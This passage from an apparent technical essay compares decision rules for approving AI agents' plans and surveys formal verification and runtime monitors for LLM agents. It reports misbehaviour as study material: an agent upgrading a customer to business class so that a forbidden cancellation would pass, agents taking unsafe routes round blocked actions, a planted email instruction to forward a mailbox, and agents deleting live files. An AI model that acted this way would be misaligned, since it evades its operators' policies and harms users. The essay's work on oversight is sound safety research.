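We can apply this to the storage bill by setting aside the three types of executor and assuming that only the number of misjudged files is uncertain. The engineer's best guess is zero. Deleting is worth 10, minus 0.5 for each misjudged file, meaning one that someone turns out to need. Archiving is worth 6, minus only 0.01 for each misjudged file, because restoring it is easy. With a floor of −5, deleting is acceptable with up to 30 misjudged files and archiving with up to 1,100.

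Suppose instead that the company needs a saving of at least 8. Archiving can't reach that even if nothing goes wrong, while deleting reaches it with up to 4 misjudged files, so deleting is now the more robust plan. A maximin engineer who thinks up to 20 files could be misjudged would still archive, because archiving guarantees 5.8 and deleting guarantees 0.

In an FAQ, Ben-Haim (2010) uses this kind of reversal to argue that info-gap and maximin are different rules. If neither option can guarantee the required result, he would choose the one that achieves it over the wider range of surprises. He also cites theorems showing that, under certain conditions, making a decision more robust never makes success less likely, even when the probabilities are unknown.

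This is a sensible way to pursue a saving the company needs, but a reckless way to approve deletions. An approval floor limits harm, so it will normally be low. Ben-Haim accepts that the two methods choose the same option when the requirement is low enough.

If the floor is low, however, an engineer who picks the most robust option will refuse every time, just as under maximin. Refusing is worth exactly 0 however many files the agent would have misjudged, so with a floor of −5 its robustness has no limit. Ben-Haim makes the general point that no option is more robust than staying put if staying put is certain to meet the requirement. For approvals, info-gap robustness therefore works better as a test ("does this plan still meet the floor if the agent misjudges up to 500 files?") than as a ranking.

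### Is info-gap just maximin?

Sniedovich proved that info-gap is a special case of maximin. In the proof, the decision-maker chooses a plan and a distance α, then an opponent called Nature picks the worst possibility within U(α). The payoff is α if the outcome still meets the floor and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing the plan and distance with the highest worst-case payoff gives exactly the same answer as info-gap.

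Ben-Haim replies that an observer can always *describe* someone who follows info-gap as following maximin, by attributing to them a suitable belief about how bad things can get. But the decision-maker can't choose that belief. Someone who thinks 20 files could go wrong can't decide to believe that only 4 could just because the calculation then gives a better result.

Both are right. The proof is sound, but its maximin player cares about how much error a plan tolerates, while the ordinary player cares about money. Two people with the same beliefs and the same storage table can therefore choose differently.

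Something similar happens in robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that seeks solutions that hold up when the data are wrong. According to *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023), robust satisficing methods fix an acceptable level of performance and let the size of the uncertainty set vary, whereas classical methods fix the size of the set. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the two approaches choose different solutions. One solution has the best worst case when uncertainty is small, and another does when it is large. The satisficing method picks a third, which doesn't have the best worst case at any level of uncertainty.

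Sniedovich's other objection is more serious for a reviewer. Info-gap searches outwards from the best estimate and stops at the first unacceptable outcome, so its result doesn't depend on how far the possibilities extend beyond that point. If uncertainty is severe, the estimate is probably poor, and the area around it may be the wrong place to look.

Ben-Haim answers that large robustness justifies confidence over a wide area and small robustness doesn't, and that the analyst must judge whether robustness is large or small. This works when errors vary by degree. But the developer whose agent cleared out a test copy could have allowed for any number of misjudged files in the copy without accounting for junctions, which sent the deletion into the live files.

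### The flight to Chicago

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that people who didn't know what place they would have in society would choose its institutions by maximin, judging a society by how its worst-off member fares. In the best-known attack on maximin, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi replied that nobody could live by such a rule.

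He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there the next day, and the plane might crash. Because dying is worse than having a poor job, someone following maximin has to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. For the same reason, they could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

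Harsanyi attributes the problem to maximin's lack of *continuity*. As the chance of a crash shrinks towards zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but under maximin its influence stays the same until the chance is exactly zero. He accepts that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but he thinks this happens only when maximising expected utility would give much the same advice, and he always favours expected utility when the two differ substantially.

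Rawls asked for care with counterexamples because every theory is wrong somewhere, and a counterexample may show only that. Harsanyi answers that his counterexamples show a fault in the most basic principle of Rawls's theory. Most of them also apply to approving an agent's plans. For example, an engineer who refuses every plan that could conceivably end in disaster will get no use out of an agent.

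Wald originally defended the rule on the grounds that the decision-maker may have no probabilities to use. This defence applies to the engineer but not to the traveller, because airlines have accident records, while the engineer's choice between deleting and archiving depends on a chance of destruction too small to measure in a few dozen jobs. Any estimate of that chance is even less reliable if the executor might be hostile.

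Unlike a traveller, who can't buy a ticket that rules out a crash, an engineer can often prevent the worst execution by rewriting the plan or blocking a command. Refusing a plan because of its worst case is less absurd when the agent can propose another within minutes that doesn't have that worst case. Harsanyi's objection still applies fully to tasks that can't reasonably be made safe.

### The worst of several probability estimates

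Harsanyi's side would still say that an engineer who is unsure of the probability should average over the possible values. Suppose the engineer thinks the chance of destruction is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.003. The average is 0.002. With the difference taken from the careful column, deleting is then worth 6.51 and archiving 5.64, so the engineer deletes.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give a different answer. The decision-maker keeps a whole set C of probability distributions, works out a plan's expected value under each, and scores the plan by the lowest:

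J(d) = the minimum, over every P in C, of the expected value of d under P

Let C contain every chance of destruction from 0.001 to 0.003. Both options lose value as that chance rises, so each is worth least at 0.003, where deleting is worth 5.50 and archiving 5.64. The engineer therefore archives, which is the opposite of the earlier decision, although the evidence is the same.

The expected-execution rule and maximin are the two extremes of this rule. If C contains only one distribution, the score is the ordinary expected value. If C contains every possible distribution, one of them puts all the probability on the worst execution, so the score is W(d) and the engineer refuses. Between these extremes, the engineer can be very pessimistic and still choose archiving, which scores higher than refusing until C allows about an 81% chance of destruction.

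Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences, two of which separate it from the standard theory. The first, *uncertainty aversion*, means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, if one bet pays when the agent is careful and another pays the same amount when it isn't, half of each pays a fixed amount either way, so a person who distrusts their own probabilities may well prefer the mixture. The second, *certainty-independence*, weakens the standard requirement that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has a guaranteed result, because an uncertain one might hedge one option and not the other.

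They prove that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions, and routine ones such as consistency, behaves as if minimising over a set of distributions. The preferences determine the set, unless the person is indifferent between everything. So the rule is not just a failure to average properly. But the engineer can't use the theorem to decide whether C should stop at 0.003 or 0.03.

Engineers have the same difficulty with a similar method, *distributionally robust optimisation*, which allows every distribution within some distance r of an estimate. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) reports complaints that the set of distributions may have to be needlessly large to include the true one, and that r is hard to choose or interpret. Its remedy is to start from an acceptable target instead. This is probably right for approvals, since a company can more easily say what loss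 it could bear than how far its probability estimates might be from the truth.

### One far-fetched execution

Harsanyi's point about continuity also applies to a floor. Suppose the engineer's floor is −50. If the destructive execution were impossible, the deletion plan would pass, because its worst case would be −20. But the plan would fail if someone then thought of a way for the agent to destroy everything, even if the chance of it were one in a trillion.

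In this case, the new execution lowers the average of the worst 5% by only 1,000 × 10⁻¹² / 0.05, or 2 × 10⁻⁸. A reviewer who trusts the one-in-a-trillion probability should base the decision on that average, or simply on the expected value. But a probability that small is hard to trust because it normally comes from multiplying several small probabilities as if they were independent, and it is meaningless if someone is trying to bring the outcome about.

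People who use worst-case methods limit the cases they consider. Ben-Haim warns that a worst case drawn from everything the laws of science allow may be uselessly conservative. He says the method needs a *meaningful* worst case, which takes knowledge and judgement to identify. Sniedovich quotes a worst-case design textbook's advice to choose scenarios carefully from among the genuinely likely ones.

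This is sound advice, but it reintroduces probability, because leaving out an execution as too unlikely is a probability judgement, even if a rough one. The other challenge that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss is whether robust satisficing depends on such hidden judgements. For approvals, it largely does, since a reviewer who uses a floor must still decide which executions are worth considering. That is less demanding than estimating the probability of each one, and easier to get roughly right.

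A reviewer can also make the cut-off explicit. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2020) study a robot that has watched people set a dinner table and isn't sure which rules they were following. For example, the people may have put the plates down before the cutlery because a rule required it, or by coincidence. Under one of the paper's criteria, the robot ranks the possible rules by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their total reaches 1 − δ, and ignores the rest. A reviewer could treat executions in the same way. Executions below the cut-off would then have no influence on the decision, even if they were catastrophic, so the reviewer has to consider the size of the possible loss when setting δ. Alternatively, the reviewer could consider only executions in which a limited number of things go wrong at once.

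### Menus and ties

Minimax regret gave the answer that many people would want in the storage case, but the answer depends on which other options happen to be available. Suppose the engineer could also commission an outside audit of the agent. The audit costs 15 if the agent is careful. If the agent is careless or destructive, the audit is worth 20, because it uncovers the fault before the agent does damage elsewhere. The best value in the careless and destructive columns rises from 0 to 20, and the largest regrets become:

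| Option | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Archive | 4 | 21 |
| Refuse | 10 | 20 |
| Audit | – | 25 |

The engineer now refuses. The audit is the third-best option, so the engineer doesn't commission it, and nothing about archiving or refusing has changed.

A defender of the rule can say that regret is supposed to work this way, because missing a good opportunity is a real loss and its size depends on what was possible. This argument is reasonable for a company comparing a fixed list of designs. It is much weaker for approvals, where the agent often writes the list. An agent could change the verdict on its preferred plan by adding an alternative that nobody would choose. A floor doesn't have this weakness, because the reviewer judges each plan separately.

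A simpler defect of maximin is that it can't separate plans with the same worst case. A plan to archive just one folder is worth 1 with a careful executor and −1 otherwise. The full archive plan is worth 6 with a careful executor and −1 otherwise. Maximin ranks the two equally because both have a security level of −1, even though the full plan is better with a careful executor and no worse with any other.

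The usual way to break a tie between worst cases is to compare the second-worst cases, then the third-worst, and so on until two differ. Harsanyi notes that Rawls adopted this version for comparing societies. Here the second-worst cases also tie at −1, and the full plan wins on the third-worst, 6 to 1. With a floor, the tie doesn't matter because both plans pass, and an engineer who has to pick one can choose by expected value.

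### The same trade-off in early planning programs

In the early 1990s, researchers were already building programs that planned for actions that might fail, and they had to decide how cautious the plans should be.

*Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pimentel and Brem, 1994) describes a planner with a *robustness factor*, R, which the user sets to at least 0 and less than 1. The planner rescales every final state's value to a number V between 0 and 1, replaces V with V^(1−R), and maximises the average. When R is 0, this is the ordinary average. As R rises, the differences among good outcomes shrink and a very bad outcome weighs more.

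They tested the planner on a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks and sometimes fails. A block scores more the higher it sits, and some blocks are worth more than others. With R = 0.5, the planner chose a tall stack that would score 51 if all six moves worked but 13 if just the first three did. With R = 0.6, it first put the most valuable block in a safe, lower position. The best possible score fell to 43, but once two moves had succeeded, the score couldn't end up below 23. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this more cautious plan had an average score less than 2% lower (31.50 against 32.06) and a standard deviation almost 30% smaller (6.82 against 9.67).

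Pimentel and Brem recommend the cautious plan to a user who wants to "guarantee" (their quotation marks) a score above 20, although the arm can still fail on its first moves. With the storage figures, their formula ranks archiving first once R passes about 0.65, and it never ranks refusing first. The formula uses expected value with an added aversion to bad outcomes, so it still needs the 0.001.

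Goldman and Boddy (1994), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, proposed a planner that looks for a plan that reaches its goal with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. They placed it between two existing kinds of planner. One lists the possible outcomes of each action without their likelihoods and tries to plan for all of them. The other maximises expected utility, which they agreed was ideally "the Right Thing" but found hard to use, because nobody could reliably translate a planner's goals into utilities. They modelled their approach on the engineering of risky systems, where a customer specifies a maximum failure rate.

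Whether the plan passes then depends on how success is defined. If success means losing nothing irreplaceable, the storage deletion succeeds with probability 0.999 and passes at ε = 0.01. If it means deleting nothing that anyone needs, the probability is 0.95 and the plan does not pass. The size of the loss when an execution fails does not affect either result, and the average of the worst 5% is more informative about that.

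Goldman and Boddy also show how a plan can look safer than it is. A skier plans to drive to one resort and, if the road is closed, to try another. There is a 10% chance of a blizzard. Each road is open with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, or about 0.909 overall. A blizzard is likely to close both roads, so the chance that at least one is open is about 91.9%, less than one percentage point higher than with a single resort, and the plan fails at ε = 0.05. Treating the roads as independent would raise the estimate to about 99.2%, and the plan would pass. Backups that the agent can reach have the same flaw, since whatever leads it to delete the database may lead it to delete them too.

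## Checking every execution before a plan runs

A reviewer must find a plan's worst execution before judging the plan by it, but nobody can list every way to carry out "delete unused files". A checker avoids listing them by analyzing conditions, such as "at least one copy of the file still exists", because one condition can describe millions of executions.

### Working backwards from an acceptable result

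Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, introduced the *weakest precondition*, written wp(S, R). It is the least demanding condition on the starting situation that ensures program S will finish with R true. One calculates it backwards from R, the desired result.

Suppose a plan lets the executor free up space by either deleting one copy of a file or compressing one. Let c be the number of copies the company has, and let the acceptable result be c ≥ 1. Deleting turns c into c − 1, so the result is acceptable only if c − 1 ≥ 1, which means starting with at least two copies. Compressing doesn't change c, so one copy is enough:

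- wp(delete a copy, c ≥ 1) = (c ≥ 2)
- wp(compress a copy, c ≥ 1) = (c ≥ 1)

The executor may do either, so both conditions must hold, and the plan needs c ≥ 2. This treats the choice as demonic. If the engineer chose instead, one condition would be enough, and the plan would be safe for a file with a single copy.

The engineer can repair the plan by adding a backup as its first step. That step turns c into c + 1, so the requirement c ≥ 2 becomes c + 1 ≥ 2, or c ≥ 1. Another repair is to attach a *guard* to the deletion, a test that must be true before the executor may take that branch. Dijkstra's rule for a set of guarded branches is:

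wp(IF, R) = (at least one guard is true) and (for every branch i, guardᵢ ⇒ wp(branchᵢ, R))

The first part is needed because a program with no open branch gets stuck. With the guard c ≥ 2 on deleting and c ≥ 1 on compressing, every branch the executor can enter ends acceptably, and the plan again needs only c ≥ 1. The executor can safely be left to choose as long as every open branch is right. In Dijkstra's example, a program that must set m to the larger of x and y may use x if x ≥ y and y if y ≥ x. When the two are equal, both branches are open and either one gives the right result.

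This saves a great deal of work. A plan with 20 two-way choices in a row has over a million executions, but the calculation handles the choices one at a time, and its answer holds for every value of c. (The formula can get unwieldy along the way.)

The same calculation works with values. *Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, a thesis chapter on the method, replaces the requirement that both conditions hold with the minimum of the two branches' values, which gives the plan's worst-case value, W(d). The calculation assigns no probabilities to an open choice, not even one half to each branch, so a failed check isn't a prediction of harm. For example, the plan that needs two copies will turn out fine with one if the executor happens to compress it.

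Loops are much harder to check. The checker needs a condition that stays true on every round of the loop, and Dijkstra thought that finding one took "invention". No program can find one in every case, for the same reason that no program can always tell whether any given program will halt.

The calculation also covers only the final situation, so the agent that briefly put a customer database on a public server would pass.

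### Plans that succeed whatever happens

A weakest precondition determines whether a given plan is safe. Planning researchers have also built programs that search for a safe plan when actions have several possible outcomes and the planner doesn't control which one occurs.

Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, sort plans by how strongly they guarantee success. A *weak* plan has a chance of reaching the goal. A *strong* plan reaches it whatever the outcomes of its actions. A *strong cyclic* plan works by trial and error. It may have to repeat steps, but finishing always remains possible, and it finishes only at the goal.

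Suppose the goal is to archive a file without losing it. Moving the file is a weak plan if an interrupted move can destroy it. A safer plan is to copy the file, compare the two versions and delete the original only if they match. The copying might still fail. If the agent tries again after every failure, the plan is strong cyclic. If it gives up after three failures and leaves the original in place, the plan is strong, provided the engineer counts that outcome as a success.

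A planner can find strong plans by working backwards. It starts with the situations in which the goal is already true, adds every situation in which some action has *all* its outcomes inside the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. The planner chooses the action, so that choice is angelic; the environment determines the outcome, so that choice is demonic. A similar search can keep every safe action instead of just one, which leaves the executor more freedom. *Plan aggregation for strong cyclic planning in nondeterministic domains* (Alford, Kuter and colleagues, 2014) attributes much of the best-known planners' efficiency to storing whole sets of situations compactly and planning for a set at a time.

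*Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, by Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, describes a procedure that is correct and complete. Any plan it returns is strong, and it finds a strong plan if one exists. This helps a reviewer who worries about being overcautious. If the search finds no plan, the actions as described cannot guarantee the goal, so the reviewer isn't refusing just because they failed to think of a strong plan.

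A worst-case reviewer should look closely at the fairness assumption behind strong cyclic plans. These plans are sure to reach the goal only in what Alford and colleagues call fair executions, which don't repeat a loop forever when there is a way out. A flaky network probably produces fair executions, but an attacker who controls the network, or an executor that avoids finishing the job, might not.

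### A cancellation plan, step by step

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of checking to agents built on language models. The Soteria system checks an agent's plan before the agent uses any tool, then monitors the agent while it works.

A language model drafts the rules from an organisation's policy documents and tool descriptions, and people check and correct the draft, which took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks in the study. Some rules are *tool contracts*, which have a precondition that must hold when the agent calls the tool and a postcondition that should hold afterwards. For example, the contract for a payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method before the call, and a confirmation number after it.

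Other rules, the *policy specifications*, cover the whole sequence of calls. One of the airline's rules is that an agent may not cancel a reservation without first checking that the customer hasn't already flown part of it. As a formula, it reads:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. (c′ came before c) ∧ (c′ and c concern the same reservation) ∧ (c′ returned "true")

The agent writes its plan in a small programming language that amounts to drawing a graph. The nodes are stages of the work, and each arrow between them is a step with at most one action, such as a tool call, and possibly a guard. Here is a plan for the request "Cancel reservation RES123":

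1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours ago the customer made it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise stop, because the airline doesn't permit the cancellation.
4. Cancel the reservation.

The checker goes through this graph from the start and maintains a *symbolic state*, Σ, which is a formula covering every situation the agent could be in at the current step. After step 1, Σ contains everything the lookup tool's contract guarantees about its result. After step 2, it also contains the guarantees for the tool that calculates the hours. The branch to step 4 adds "hours ≤ 24", and the other branch adds "hours > 24". If two branches meet again, the checker joins their formulas with "or". At step 4, Σ therefore covers a reservation made ten minutes ago as well as one made 23 hours ago, for any passenger.

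(Soteria carries its formula forwards while Dijkstra worked backwards, but in both cases one formula stands in for a long list of executions.)

Soteria then tries to prove three properties with Dafny, an automatic program verifier:

- Every tool call meets the tool's precondition. That is, Σ and the guard on the step together imply the precondition.
- The plan can always make progress. Each stage must be reachable, so some situation has to satisfy Σ there, and Σ must imply that at least one of the guards leading onwards is true. This second requirement is the first part of Dijkstra's rule.
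- Every policy specification holds at every point where the plan can end.

For the last of these, Soteria's symbolic state includes a log of the order, inputs and result of each call that a specification mentions. A forbidden call stays in the log even if the agent later undoes its effects, so Soteria can still detect it. Soteria also records which results went into which later inputs, so a specification can require a refund amount to come from a reservation lookup rather than be made up by the agent.

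The cancellation plan can't get stuck, but it breaks the rule about flown flights. When it ends with a cancellation, the log contains a call to Cancel but no call to NoFlown. Dafny reports the error, and Soteria returns the plan to the agent with the name of the specification the plan violates. The agent gets up to eight retries, and it can fix this plan by adding the missing NoFlown check after the lookup.

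A reviewer who used the expected-execution rule might well have approved the original plan. Few customers will have flown on a reservation they made within the last 24 hours, so the plan would nearly always have produced the right result. The airline's software wouldn't have blocked the exceptions, because it carries out any cancellation the agent requests.

For longer jobs, the agent can combine ready-made *sub-plans*, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding. Soteria verifies each sub-plan separately and then relies only on its contract, as if it were a tool. In a test on the airline tasks with OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

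### What the monitor adds

A proof about a plan holds only if the agent follows the plan, and a language model may not. Also, if no plan passes verification within the retry limit, Soteria proceeds with the best partly verified one. Soteria therefore also uses a *runtime monitor*, which checks each action just before the agent takes it. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and tests the specifications on the extended record. If the call would violate a specification, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason, and the agent can look at its plan for another way forward.

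In this arrangement the agent may leave the plan, so the admissible set contains every sequence of calls that satisfies the specifications, including sequences that don't appear in the graph. He and colleagues also built a strict mode, in which the agent may take only the steps in a fully verified plan. This makes the admissible set match the plan, but it can also block harmless calls. For example, if a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, the strict mode blocks the lookup.

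They tested the looser arrangement on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and command lines. They compared it with an agent that had no safeguards and with three existing safeguards. NeMo Guardrails uses a second language model to judge each action, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check actions against written rules.

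The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule. The best result among the four alternatives is in brackets.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 (50.0) | 35.1 (20.2) | 11.6 (2.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 (36.0) | 45.6 (38.6) | 16.3 (2.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 (30.0) | 56.1 (31.6) | 9.3 (4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 (56.0) | 90.4 (46.5) | 18.6 (11.6) |

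With Soteria, no model broke a specification on any task. With each alternative, every model committed between 5 and 42 violations on every benchmark. Because He and colleagues counted violations with the same specifications that the monitor enforces, the lack of violations shows only that the monitor works as designed, and the success rates are more informative.

Those rates mostly come from a single attempt at each task. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three retries instead of eight to save money, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's advantage may therefore be small for that model. The gaps for the two Claude models on the customer-service tasks are much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

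To see which parts of Soteria mattered, they added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Setup | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

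Verifying the plan barely reduced the violations, and only the monitor removed them. Unverified plans can't be the main reason the violations persisted, at least for GPT-5.4-mini, since nearly all its plans passed once it had sub-plans. More likely, the agent had a sound plan and didn't follow it. This is the study's most important result for a reviewer, because proving that every execution of a plan is acceptable does little good if nothing makes the executor follow the plan.

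The experiment has no arm with a monitor and no plan, so it doesn't show that a monitor would be enough alone. A monitor judges one call at a time, so it can block a file write that the agent hasn't prepared for, but it can't make the agent read the file back afterwards. It may also block an action too late, after earlier actions have left the agent with no acceptable way to finish. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correctly completed in most settings, because the agents kept finding other unsafe routes.

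A plan can also make an agent more likely to act when it should. On the retail tasks, the unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 often collected everything it needed and then didn't act. In one case it made 11 lookups for a simple exchange and then passed the customer to a human. It took the required action in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. When a plan named the action and its inputs, the agent took the action every time. This is why Soteria beat the unguarded agent on retail, 90.4% to 53.5%, even when the agent's violations are ignored.

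The result was the opposite on Toolathlon. If violations are ignored, the unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks (30.2%), while Soteria completed 8 (18.6%). Only 5 of the 13 were free of violations, so Soteria did better if every violation counts as a failure. But the most common violations were writing a file without looking at the folder first and not reading the file back afterwards. A company might reasonably prefer 13 finished jobs, some of them done a little carelessly, to 8 that followed every rule. The Toolathlon rules also forbid `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole folders without asking for confirmation, and few companies would accept that violation. Minor and serious violations count the same under a specification, because an execution either satisfies it or doesn't, however small the harm.

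### Other things to prove

Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, proposes requiring the agent to submit its plan with a proof that the plan is safe. A simple program would check the proof before anything ran. Checking a proof is easy even when producing one is hard, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent that wrote it.

The agent would also have to write the complete plan before reading any of the data. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's emails, and one contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. By the time the agent opens that email, the plan is fixed, so the instruction can't add a step. If a bad step gets into the plan another way, such as through a dishonest description of the email tool, the checker can still catch it with a rule that email contents must never flow into a message to an outside address.

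Meijer's best example shows how a correct proof can support a terrible plan. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The obvious specification is that neither file exists afterwards. The agent submits a plan to delete `*.txt`, which means every text file in the folder, and the proof succeeds because those two files would be gone. The proof fails once the specification includes a *frame condition*, a clause stating that everything the user didn't name stays as it was. In a specification, the frame condition rules out everything else the executor might do along the way, as the operator *only* did for permissions.

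His article is a proposal without experiments. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tests a system, but it verifies a filter on the agent's actions instead of the plan. A language model turns a safety request into a short program that allows or blocks actions, and a list of constraints on that program. A verifier proves that the program meets the constraints, and the program then checks each action before the agent takes it.

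VeriGuard did well against attacks on the agent, such as planted instructions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence. VeriGuard stopped them all, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. Asking a language model to judge each action also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. It is hard to credit the proof with VeriGuard's results, because when Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of the system one by one, attacks had already fallen to zero before the formal verification step. As with Soteria, blocking the action made the difference. When they instead warned the agent about a violation and let it choose a new course, 11.9% of attacks still succeeded.

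In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the software through which the agent acts rather than the plan. They assume that the language model may request any action from a fixed list, in any order, which is the most extreme form of demonic choice. They prove that the software carries out only actions the policy allows, whatever the model requests.

PocketFlow, a small program for building agents, has a verified version that reads files only inside one folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps. The proof requires no assumptions about the model's training, ability or intentions, which makes it attractive if the executor might be hostile. But it does require every effect the agent can have to pass through the verified software. The guarantee also weakens as the list of allowed actions broadens, and it is worth very little if one of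 those actions is "run any command".

For the storage bill, an interface that let the agent archive files but not delete them would guarantee the archive plan's worst case of −1. It wouldn't help with the deletion plan, because the software can confine an agent to one folder but can't determine which files in it the engineer wants to keep.

### What a proof can miss

All of these methods work best when the agent knows at the start what it will do. An agent that is fixing a bug runs a test, reads the error and only then decides on its next step, so most of its plan doesn't exist when the reviewer would like to check it. Soteria rejects plans whose steps loop back, which rules out "keep trying until the test passes". In a conversation it writes and verifies a new plan at every turn. For Claude Opus 4.6, this raised the average cost of an airline task from 32 cents to 80. (On Toolathlon, where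 one plan covers the whole task, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43.)

Alternatively, the checker can assume that the unpredictable part, the language model, does each step as described. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies a workflow on this assumption, then tests the assumption on the actual run, partly by asking another language model. The test can identify the step that went wrong, but only after the agent has taken it.

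A proof also depends on the tool contracts being accurate. For the agent that followed junctions out of a test copy and into the live files, a natural contract for the deletion tool would be that it removes everything in the given folder and changes nothing outside it. With that contract, a checker would have proved the plan safe, including the frame condition, and the agent would still have deleted the live files. Soteria compares each tool's result with its contract and stops the agent if they disagree, which protects the remaining steps but doesn't restore the deleted files.

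Some harms aren't covered by any specification. In one of the airline tasks, an unguarded agent set out to cancel a reservation that didn't qualify for cancellation. Business-class reservations do qualify, so the agent upgraded the customer to business class and then cancelled. This was an unintended workaround that the airline's policy doesn't permit, according to He and colleagues, but the benchmark gave it full marks.

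Their monitor would have stopped the agent for a different reason, because the agent had skipped the flown check. One of their two formulas about cancelling requires that check, and the other accepts any reservation that a lookup shows as business class. An agent that upgraded the customer, looked the reservation up again, ran the check and then cancelled would satisfy both. This sequence is easy to forbid once someone has noticed it, but He and colleagues had gone through the policy clause by clause and still found wrong or missing specifications while auditing their results.

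Leaving the job to a language model is riskier. On one benchmark in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A bad specification may also be hard to detect. In one of Moon and Varshney's runs, a language model wrote a safety condition about the items in a list that the program never filled. The condition was true of every item because the list was empty, and the specification passed all three of their quality tests.

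### Secrets and the order of events

This kind of checking cannot verify some requirements, even when the specification and contracts are right. Suppose the company archives its staff files with an outside storage firm. The contents are encrypted, but the firm can see the names on the files, and the plan lets the executor upload the files in any order. No order is harmful in itself, but if the executor uploads the files in order of salary, anyone at the firm who works out the pattern learns who earns more than whom.

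The executor has followed the plan and still revealed the secret. Computer scientists call this the *refinement paradox*, where refinement means making a plan more specific by settling some of its open details. If every execution of a plan has some property, such as leaving at least one copy of each file, refinement preserves that property. Dijkstra could therefore leave it "entirely to the circumstances" how and when a program's open choices would be settled. But refinement can break secrecy, because secrecy is a property of the whole set of executions. The upload order reveals nothing about the salaries as long as any order could have occurred with any salaries, and that stops being true once the executor chooses the order based on the salaries.

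This is a problem for the worst-case rule, because no single order has a low value. To find the harm, the reviewer has to compare executions and check whether the executor would have used the same order if the salaries had been different. A rule about data flow may not help, because the agent never sends a salary to anyone. Moon and Varshney exclude such side channels, along with timing, from their proof.

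The engineer can prevent this leak by specifying the upload order in advance, for instance by requiring alphabetical order, or by having a separate program shuffle the files. Either way, the engineer has to notice that the order matters, even though every order looks equally harmless.

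## Deciding how much freedom to give the executor

An engineer who fixes the upload order narrows the plan instead of refusing it. With enough narrowing, only one execution remains, and the engineer only has to decide whether it is acceptable. But an executor with no choices can't adapt. Brihaye and Goeminne (2023), in *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, point out that if the one prescribed move is unavailable, perhaps because of a bug, everything stops. The agent may also know things the engineer doesn't, such as which folders a team still opens every week.

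So the engineer wants the approval that gives the executor the most freedom while keeping the worst permitted execution acceptable. Computer scientists and economists have both worked out what form this approval takes, under different assumptions about what the reviewer knows.

### As few prohibitions as possible

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game in which a controller picks actions, an environment responds and may work against it, and chance settles some of the outcomes. An ordinary *strategy* gives the controller one action for each situation, while a *multi-strategy* gives it a set of allowed actions to choose from. A strategy *complies* with a multi-strategy if it picks only allowed actions. A multi-strategy is *sound* if every compliant strategy meets the requirement, whatever the environment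 does. A multi-strategy is therefore an approval written out situation by situation, and checking that it is sound means checking its worst case.

In one example, a robot has to cross a small grid in at most 5 moves on average, and a second robot may get in its way. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, while going east and then south takes 5. A method that looks for the best strategy returns only the first route, but a sound multi-strategy can allow both because both meet the limit. It only has to rule out going north after going south.

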